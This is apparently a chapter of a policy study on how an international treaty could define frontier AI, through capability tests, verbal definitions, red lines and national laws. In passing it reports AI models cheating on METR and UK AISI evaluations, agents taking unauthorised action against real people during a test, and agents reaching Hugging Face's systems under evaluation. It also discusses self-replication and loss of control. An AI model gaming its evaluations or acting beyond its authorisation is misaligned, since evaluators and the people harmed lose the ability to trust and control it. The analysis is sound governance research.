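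The higher level, "Critical", concerns the risk that an expert could use the model to develop a highly dangerous new threat. No group of people can supply a baseline for that, so OpenAI set provisional marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It admits that setting them is difficult. One test asks the model to predict how small changes affect a human protein. Astra scored 0.40, below the mark of 0.60. The protein is harmless, so the result is informative only if skill with it carries over to pathogens.

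### OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the Critical level for cyberattacks in words, with no pass mark. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened systems are those whose owners have added strong defences.

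In August 2026, OpenAI said its preliminary test results for Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, making it the first model to receive that designation. The company made the judgement itself, using both scored tests and expert trials.

The scored tests were less useful than they seemed. Astra got 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that Astra's training data had included the answers. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled another from a different year, and used that one to break in. OpenAI then built a new set of tasks from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

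Trials that OpenAI's own security experts supervised without giving the model any ideas probably counted for more. Astra broke out of a widely used browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break out of the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI has not named the products because their makers may not have fixed the flaws yet, so outsiders can't repeat the trials.

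One outside company, Irregular, ran its own tests. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 tasks on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious zero-days in a common database system and in mobile phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and both of OpenAI's conditions require hardened targets. Its results therefore support a large gain in ability but don't confirm the designation. Test conditions may explain part of the difference between Irregular's results and OpenAI's. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's test environments had no connection to the public internet.

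Irregular's figures also show how hard it is to grade tasks in advance. Irregular sorts its tasks by predicted difficulty, but Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" tasks and only 30 per cent of the "Medium" ones. A treaty triggered by success on Hard tasks would depend on those predictions.

OpenAI was in doubt and chose the stricter label. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the extra safeguards could interrupt users' legitimate work. But OpenAI may also benefit from a reputation for having the most formidable model. A government that wanted to keep a model outside a treaty could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same evidence by pointing to Irregular's result and to the word "many".

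### Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also defines its levels in words. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of its policy, defines a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use existing chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5.

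Deciding whether a model crosses the CB-2 line is getting harder. In the June 2026 system card *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Many negotiators would think a treaty should cover such a model.

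Anthropic has also changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold once referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading the new wording is more demanding, so fewer models would meet it. The company can make such a change by itself, whereas a party to a treaty would expect to be consulted before the treaty's wording changed.

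Outsiders have only partly checked these judgements. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of Anthropic's next model, used the public evidence and noted how much the decision depended on labour-intensive evaluations. Those are slow and costly to repeat. Anthropic now relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* of an online guide to its evaluations. That may well be sensible for a company, but a treaty trigger has to give a yes-or-no answer.

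### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs a test that comes closer to a usable trigger. It built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first full success, by an Anthropic model from April 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the next, by GPT-5.5.

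| Model | Runs that completed the attack | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | about 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |

Suppose a treaty covered any model that completed the attack in at least a quarter of its runs. It would cover Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten runs, but not GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two, although ten runs are far too few to tell the models apart. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 11 to 60 per cent for Mythos Preview and about 6 to 51 per cent for GPT-5.5. If a single success were enough, the result would depend on the number of runs. A model that succeeds one time in ten would have a 27 per cent chance of being covered after three runs and a 65 per cent chance after ten.

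The result also depends on how much the tester spends. UK AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per run, and the best models' results were still improving at that limit. UK AISI later found that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and how fast the frontier seems to advance. A country with a small testing budget could honestly report a low score for a model that a richer country would find dangerous.

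A pass supports only a fairly narrow conclusion, because the simulated network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks to which it already had access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences. When the institute tested GPT-5.5, no model had yet completed the institute's simulation of an industrial control system.

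Small changes in testing also reorder the models. UK AISI first put Mythos Preview's success rate on its expert-level tasks at 73 per cent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* later put Mythos Preview at 68.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 71.4. The set of tasks or runs had presumably changed. An agreement with a pass mark of 70 per cent would have covered Mythos Preview under the first report but not the second.

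### Several scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for the same model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The scores differed because of the harness, the software around a model that passes it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, and the higher one from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory of the game. As noze's *GPT-6 Astra* argues, both figures are legitimate, but they describe a complete system and mean little unless one knows its configuration.

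The higher score is more relevant to a treaty about danger, because an attacker will use whatever harness works best, but the standard harness is fairer for a treaty that compares companies or countries. If a clause gives only the test's name and a pass mark of 80 per cent, the parties can choose which harness to use.

METR, an American research group, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. In June 2026 it put the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the horizon, and counting them as successes raises it. A treaty that required tests of any model with a horizon of at least eight hours would cover GPT-5.6 Sol on all three figures. If the threshold were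 40 hours, whether the treaty covered the model would depend on how cheating was counted. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks that long.

Models have cheated on METR's tasks, and UK AISI found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations. It's not obvious that cheating should count as failure, since a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some hacking skill.

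Tests also become obsolete as models improve. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected version, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated, meaning that it no longer separates strong models from one another. OpenAI likewise dropped the tests it had used for its High cyber level because its models had saturated them.

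This matters most for a treaty meant to pick out the leading models, because it would need a new test each time the old one saturated. FrontierMath would have needed replacing in less than half the time the GGE spent on its last mandate. A pass mark that corresponds to a dangerous ability still works when every new model passes, because every new model is then dangerous.

### Testing between rivals

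A company that tests its own model can act on a doubtful result the same day, but between governments the first difficulty is timing. Tests come after training, when someone could already steal or misuse the weights. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September, so a foreign government would have had two days to react. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a Geneva security institute, describes a June 2026 US executive order that provides for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Testers could also examine a half-trained model, but later training may add abilities they didn't see.

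Another difficulty is that the test questions need to stay secret. If a treaty published them in an annex, developers could train on them, and a good test of bioweapons knowledge is also a partial guide to bioweapons. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports a proposal from Canada's institute that testers should be open about their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous data. That works among friendly governments, but a rival government would have to accept a result from questions it had never seen.

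A cyber test can produce weapons. While Irregular was testing Astra, the model wrote a working attack on a widely used database system. Irregular and OpenAI are reporting the flaws they found to the software's makers. A government agency running the same test under a treaty might prefer to keep the flaws secret, and other governments would suspect it of doing so.

Tests can also go wrong. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Such an accident could damage the agreement the test was meant to support if the tester and the victims were from different states.

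Capability tests also need a tester whom other countries trust. A tester who wants a low score can simply use plain instructions, a small budget and a basic harness, and nobody could easily prove bad faith. Rivals would therefore find self-testing by a national laboratory unconvincing. A foreign tester would need access to the model, but could question it over a remote connection without seeing its weights. However, the model may refuse to answer. For its most sensitive biological tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which it had not trained to decline, and few governments would let such a version of their best model answer questions from abroad.

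Models with published weights avoid the access problem. In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, without needing Beijing's permission. They found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. But Beijing has no reason to treat their finding as neutral, and China can't test the strongest American models in the same way because their weights aren't published.

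### What the national institutes found

Governments have tried joint testing since 2024, through what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has ten members (Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), and China isn't one of them.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that on a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore measured 89.9 per cent, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4, even though all three had agreed on the general method and two had used identical worked examples in their instructions. The teams exchanged their code and records and traced the differences to how the software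 read the model's answers and how long it allowed them to be. After these were corrected, Singapore measured 96.2.

A reading test produced a wider gap that nobody could correct in this way. The United States asked the model to reason step by step, spent time improving its instructions, and measured a score of 82.7. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and measured 77.5 and 73.3. None of the three had made a mistake, but with a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only the American test.

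These were easy tests of an open model by three friendly governments whose experts met every week. Later exercises were harder. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) covers a round of tests in different languages. The next round, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Office was one of only three members to run the cyber tests. UK AISI concluded from that round that human graders need to record more than pass or fail, because a fail doesn't distinguish a model that behaved safely from one that couldn't do the task.

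The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), completed its first common guidance in July 2026, 20 months after its founding. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells testers to define beforehand what they are measuring, to check for saturation and contamination, and to record every change they make while drawing out a model's abilities. It requires identical scoring across models but allows instructions to vary, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another.

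The guidance leaves out tests of agents, assessments that need subject experts, studies of how much a model helps a person do something, and how to interpret results. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 depend on these. Agreement among the members is also limited in another way. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said when describing the network's early consensus that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there.

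### Agreed procedures and laboratories

Supporters of capability triggers can answer that governments set up inspection regimes without waiting for a perfect measure. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors send samples to laboratories that have proved their competence in regular trials, and at least two laboratories analyse each sample. Governments accept the result because they accepted the procedure beforehand. The blinding-laser protocol's limit of 20/200 vision is also arbitrary, but it is useful because governments agreed on it in advance.

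The joint exercises give this reply some support. After the three institutes shared their code, two of them got results within 0.2 percentage points of each other on the mathematics test. A treaty could prescribe the harness, the token budget, the number of runs, and how to treat refusals and cheating, and it could name several laboratories to run the tests. These rules would need a long annex, which states have accepted in earlier agreements.

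Such an annex could also give more weight to high scores than to low ones. A high score is decent evidence of an ability if the tester has ruled out contamination, but a low score proves little, because better instructions or longer runs might bring out more ability. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound for this reason. A treaty might cover a model once it reaches the pass mark at any approved laboratory and a second laboratory reproduces the result. Lax testing by a home laboratory would then not be enough to keep a model outside the rules, provided that other laboratories had access to it.

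The comparison with chemistry holds less well over time. A nerve agent's molecular structure stays the same, but a test of AI models may saturate in little more than a year, so the parties would also have to agree on its successors. An AI model's score can also rise when the laboratory spends more money, which has no equivalent in identifying a nerve agent. The abilities that worry governments most appear in long tasks carried out by agents, and the institutes' network has not yet written its common guidance for these tasks.

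## Describing frontier AI in words, without a number or a test

Governments that cannot agree on a number or a test can still describe the systems they mean in words, as the main international texts on AI do. A description needs no laboratory or technical annex, although the talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) show that agreeing on a description can take years. It is still difficult to say whether a particular model fits the description. The answer depends on who decides, what evidence they use and what they compare the model with.

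### "Most advanced"

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The word "today's" has two readings. If it refers to November 2023, the standard is fixed at roughly the level of GPT-4, and every later model that reaches it counts. By 2026 that would include many models, some of which run on a personal computer. If it refers to the date when someone applies the definition, the standard rises as more capable models are released, and only the newest leading models meet it.

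The signatories didn't say which they meant. The first reading seems to go out of date quickly. An explainer from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, lists ChatGPT, Claude, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney as examples of frontier AI, and the last two only make pictures.

The declaration also covers "specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, such as a program for designing molecules. The 2023 paper that popularised the term "frontier AI" had left such systems out. As worded, the declaration requires such a program to match or exceed the most advanced models as well. But it is unclear how anyone would compare a molecule-design program with a chatbot, except by how much harm each could do.

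Nobody is responsible for deciding which models qualify. The signatories allowed each country to classify risks according to its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so the United States and China could each conclude that its own models fall outside the definition. They also accepted that the capabilities of these models "are not fully understood", which is a problem because the definition depends on those capabilities.

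Also in 2023, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a voluntary code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It addresses developers of "the most advanced AI systems" and then shortens this to "advanced AI systems". The official summary, the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement*, leaves out "most" and gives foundation models and generative AI as examples, so read literally it covers any image generator. The difference matters little in a voluntary code that encourages companies to assess themselves, but in a binding treaty the word "most" could determine whether a company slightly behind the leaders is covered.

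"Advanced" and "frontier" also tend to define each other. *Double-edged tech*, a brief by the Centre for Future Generations, defines advanced AI as "highly capable, general-purpose frontier AI models and systems".

A phrase like "most advanced" never goes out of date, because some model is always the most advanced. The parties would not have to raise a number every few years, as they would with a compute threshold. But developers could not be sure in advance whether the phrase would cover their models. Suppose a company spends nine months training what it expects to be the best model in the world, and two rivals release better ones in the eighth month. The company's model may never count as "most advanced", in which case the duties it thought it had during training never applied. A small laboratory with a clever new method could unexpectedly find that its model is covered.

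A developer's position also depends on models it can't see, if the comparison includes those that rivals keep for internal use. And different models lead at different tasks, so a treaty would have to say which tasks a model must be advanced at.

### A definition that covers almost everything

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, chose a definition that makes no comparison. Its convention on AI defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and its examples of outputs range from forecasts to decisions. This covers both the best model in the world and a spam filter that has learned from examples. It excludes ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet that adds up a column, mainly through the word "infers".

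The convention's article on scope limits it to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities, but for companies it may either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". National defence is outside the convention, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

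Research on systems not yet available for use is also excluded, unless the testing could interfere with rights. This exclusion would matter for frontier AI, since the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still under evaluation. The exception for risky testing might have covered them, but only if someone had recognised the risk beforehand.

So each party largely decides for itself, guided by how severe and how likely the harm is, though the parties can also meet and recommend interpretations. This freedom probably helped states accept such a broad definition. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary, lists the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan among the early signatories, but no state had ratified the convention when the commentary appeared.

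Cybil Portal's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the convention as technology-neutral so that it can "stand the test of time". That seems likely to work better than naming a technology, but broad wording can become outdated too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a definition of AI very similar to the convention's. It adopted its recommendation on AI in 2019 and amended the definition in 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *AI Systems*.

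### Superintelligence

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence compare AI with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be safe and "strong public buy-in". An introductory paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the sentence calling for the prohibition doesn't define the term.

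The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower standard, requiring only that the AI outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) paraphrased the idea as AI "vastly more capable than humans", without mentioning tasks.

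Suppose a system narrowly beat the best person at 600 tasks from a list of 1,000 cognitive tasks. It would be superintelligent by the press release's definition but not by the statement's, which requires a clear margin on nearly all the tasks. No agreed list exists. "All humans" is also ambiguous, since a system might beat every mathematician individually and still lose to a thousand of them working together for a year.

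Human abilities change slowly, so this standard doesn't rise with every new model. But a ban on *development* has to apply before the system exists, when there is nothing to compare with people. An inspector could instead look at what a company is trying to build, and the statement notes that many leading AI companies openly aim at superintelligence. But a company could then escape the ban by changing its stated goal. The alternative is to ban some earlier kind of system, which needs its own definition.

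The statement also leaves open who would decide whether a scientific consensus exists. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. People can sign a petition even if they interpret it differently, but if governments did the same with a treaty, their disagreement would probably emerge in their first dispute.

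### Four systems under these wordings

The table applies the definitions to four systems. The answers are interpretations, and a lawyer could argue with several of them.

| Wording | Leading general model of 2026 | New model only as good as the best of November 2023 | Program that designs toxic molecules | Spam filter that learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, "today" fixed at 2023 | Yes | Yes | Arguably | No |
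| Bletchley, "today" moving | Yes | No | Arguably | No |
| G7 code, "most advanced" | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Council of Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence | Probably not | No | No | No |

The molecule program is the hardest to classify, though it may be more dangerous than the second model. Its abilities are narrow, so wording about general-purpose or advanced systems fits it badly. A definition based on purpose might fit it better.

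### The general purpose criterion for chemicals

Some substances can kill people but also have peaceful uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with them through the general purpose criterion in Article II.

The article covers any chemical that "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" through its action on life processes, and the ingredients for making it. It exempts chemicals intended for permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The exemption applies only as long as "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

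Chlorine at a waterworks is therefore exempt, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if its owner intends to put it in shells. A laboratory may keep a few grams of nerve agent for testing gas masks, but several tonnes would be inconsistent with that purpose.

The convention also lists chemicals in schedules, but only to identify those subject to verification measures. The schedules do not limit the definition, so a newly invented nerve agent can be a chemical weapon before anyone has listed it. Numbers have a similarly limited role. A plant that can make less than a tonne of a chemical a year does not count as a chemical weapons production facility, but a smaller amount of the chemical can still be a weapon.

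An AI treaty could separate the definition from the inspection list in the same way. Its text would describe dangerous models in words, and an annex would list the ones inspectors check, perhaps using a compute threshold. The treaty's other duties would still apply to a model below the threshold.

The exemption for permitted purposes works less well for AI. The developer of a general-purpose model can truthfully say that it is for writing software and answering questions, which would exempt nearly every frontier model. But users decide what the model is actually used for, and the developer may never have met them. Quantity doesn't help either, because anyone who has a model's weights can easily copy them, and a single copy can help both a student and a poisoner.

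Other evidence could sometimes replace quantity. An inspector might ask whether a developer trained a model mostly on data about pathogens, removed its training to refuse dangerous requests, or supplied it only to a military unit. Such signs would be most useful for specialised systems like the molecule program. They would not help with loss of control, because a model that escapes its developer's control isn't serving a purpose anyone intended.

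An essay from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, contrasts chemical agents, which governments could clearly identify and ban, with AI, which it calls a collection of dual-use technologies. The contrast understates how much the Chemical Weapons Convention had to deal with dual use. The more important difference is that a tank of chlorine, unlike an AI system, normally has one purpose at a time.

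### "Can" and "designed to"

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines toxic chemicals by what they can do and munitions by their purpose. Munitions must be "specifically designed" to cause harm through those chemicals. Defining munitions by purpose works because a chemical shell has few other uses.

An AI definition based on "designed to" would miss most general-purpose models, which nobody designs as weapons, and any commercial product that an army adapted without changing its design. One based on "can", like the "is capable of" in the LAWS characterization, would cover both. But it would miss a system that someone built to cause harm and that doesn't work yet, and, in practice, any system whose dangerous abilities nobody had discovered.

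In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose defining the weaponization of AI by intent or capability. Their definition covers either "intentional employment" or "objective immediate capability" to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or to help materially with either. They include intent so that the law can distinguish a terrorist from a researcher studying poisons. They include capability because intent is hard to prove and because waiting until someone shows intent would prevent little harm.

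Their definition doesn't depend on a system's size. They cite Ukrainian forces running models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on modest hardware. They also cite a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A definition limited to the "most advanced" AI would probably miss both kinds of model, as would a compute threshold.

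Gupta and Reddie try to exclude ordinary research by counting a capability only if it is immediate or needs only "trivial modification". A crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to find military targets would not qualify. This limit is sensible for specialised systems but difficult to apply to frontier models, because a user may need only a cleverly worded request to get past their safeguards.

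Gupta and Reddie also say that a system able to generate zero-day exploits is a weaponized capability, whatever its developer intended. GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in tests, so it would seem to qualify, although defenders can use the same skill to repair software. They would exclude large models in benign use where no credible misuse scenario exists, but somebody has to judge which scenarios are credible. They propose continually updated tests to supply the evidence, so their verbal definition would still need many of the same procedures as a capability test.

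### Describing dangerous behaviour

An agreement could also name things that no AI system may do. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) distinguishes limits on how people use AI from limits on how AI systems behave, whether or not a person asked for the behaviour. One of its examples is a ban on AI systems copying themselves autonomously.

In September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The call itself specifies none. Its organisers give examples separately, including bans on two kinds of system:

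- systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization;
- systems that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control of them.

The wording about replication mixes an ability with an act. A person can authorise a model to copy itself, but the model has the ability with or without permission. A ban on the ability might cover any AI agent that can run commands on a computer holding its own weights, while nobody would break a ban on the act until an unauthorised copy exists.

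A strict reading of the termination rule could prohibit publishing the weights of any model that people might lose control of, because a developer cannot shut down everyone's copies once the weights are public. The rule's supporters may not intend this effect.

One objection is that these descriptions name an outcome rather than a system. A developer can't tell from the phrase "loss of control" whether the model it plans to train next month needs special precautions. Some behaviours are also hard to recognise. The World Economic Forum acknowledges this problem for advice on weapons of mass destruction, because whether the advice is effective depends partly on what the user already knows.

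Segerie, a lead organiser of the Global Call, told a critic that the campaign had deliberately kept its text broad. He thought the exact wording should come from negotiations, and the organisers disagreed or were unsure about several versions. The call's organisers report that workshops in five countries kept raising the same six areas of risk, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) discusses several of them, including loss of control. Agreeing on the wording is much harder than agreeing on the areas, and Segerie himself has called the red lines so far largely vague and "not yet implementable".

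Segerie also argues that a line can be useful even if its position is arbitrary. He gives the example of nuclear power and aviation, where he says the limit is a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. For AI, he suggests that a panel chosen by an international institution could estimate the probability of disaster. Engineers in those industries can base such estimates partly on how often components have failed, but there is no comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI. He also suggests drawing lines at earlier stages, such as self-improvement, before anyone builds a superintelligence. This would give more warning, but people would still have to define those stages.

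A stronger reply is that the parties need not wait to see whether a system crosses a line. *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (Fast Company South Africa, 2025) describes the idea as requiring proof in advance, through technical tests and independent verification, that it won't. The World Economic Forum suggests a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. A developer would then have to show before release that its system won't self-replicate, much as an aircraft maker must show that its aircraft is safe to fly.

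But a treaty would still have to say which developers must provide this proof, since it would make little sense to require a safety case for every spam filter. The treaty can define the obligation by naming a banned behaviour, but it needs another way to define who is covered. The Global Call would apply its thresholds to "all advanced AI providers", and the G7 code asks developers of "advanced AI systems" to test for self-replication.

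## How national laws define frontier models and where they differ

Several governments have defined frontier AI in law. Most set a threshold of training compute and added conditions, such as the developer's revenue or a right to dispute the classification. A developer can therefore face heavy duties for a model in one place and none for the same model in another. Governments that negotiate a treaty will start from these texts.

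### The definitions side by side

| Instrument | In force | Which models | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, for general-purpose models | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer may dispute this; the Commission may add models |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Foundation models above 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
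| South Korea, AI Framework Act and decree | January 2026 | Roughly 10²⁶, together with capability and effect on society | |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, for models with a link to New York |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with some main duties from 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit |
| US executive order | Signed 2 June 2026 | Those above a secret score for cyber ability | Voluntary |
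| China, TC260 framework | Guidance, not a statute | A tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ | |
| Great American AI Act | Draft of June 2026 | Those above a similar compute threshold | |

TC260 is a Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards. The thresholds for South Korea, China and the Great American AI Act come from a GCSP opinion article that cites no clauses, so they need checking against the original texts. Britain has no entry because it has no law defining frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, as Ansari notes.

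### Europe's presumption

The EU's compute threshold is a proxy for a verbal definition. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is close to the Bletchley wording. Developers can try to rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold meets this definition. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ operations has a better chance of succeeding in 2026 than it would have had in 2023, because the leading models have become more capable.

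The European Commission may designate a model below the compute threshold on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. A model can therefore come closer to designation by gaining users, even if its capabilities stay the same. Considering the number of users makes sense if the worry is a failure that affects many people at once, but that number has little to do with whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

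### One definition in three American states

The three American state laws set a fixed compute threshold. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations is covered even if its developer shows that it is harmless, and no official can extend the definition to a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵. In the bill's findings, the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need another law.

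The state laws also count compute differently from Europe. They include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but they don't mention synthetic data. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate unpublished training text, the European method gives a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. A literal reading of the Californian text gives 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold.

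California calls a developer a "frontier developer" if it has trained a frontier model or started to train one, and a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments.

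The law also defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. This definition helps to set the duties under the law, but the compute threshold determines which models it covers, so a dispute over what "evading control" means would not affect the law's scope.

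New York's original RAISE Act used a different test. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it required both 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, had the same two conditions. According to the California State Assembly, that bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

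A cost condition works like a compute threshold that rises as computing gets cheaper. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, training a model would cost $100 million only at about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If computing became half as expensive, that figure would rise to about 2.9 × 10²⁶. The condition keeps models that are cheap to train outside the rules, but a model doesn't become safer when it becomes cheaper to train.

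The original New York law also covered distilled models if they cost more than $5 million in compute. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text no longer includes the distillation clause (New York State Senate, 2026).

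State laws still differ in some ways. New York covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at its accredited universities. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. Illinois adopted the common definitions and became the first state to require large developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits start in 2028 under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that one chamber sent to the other.

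### A secret threshold in Washington

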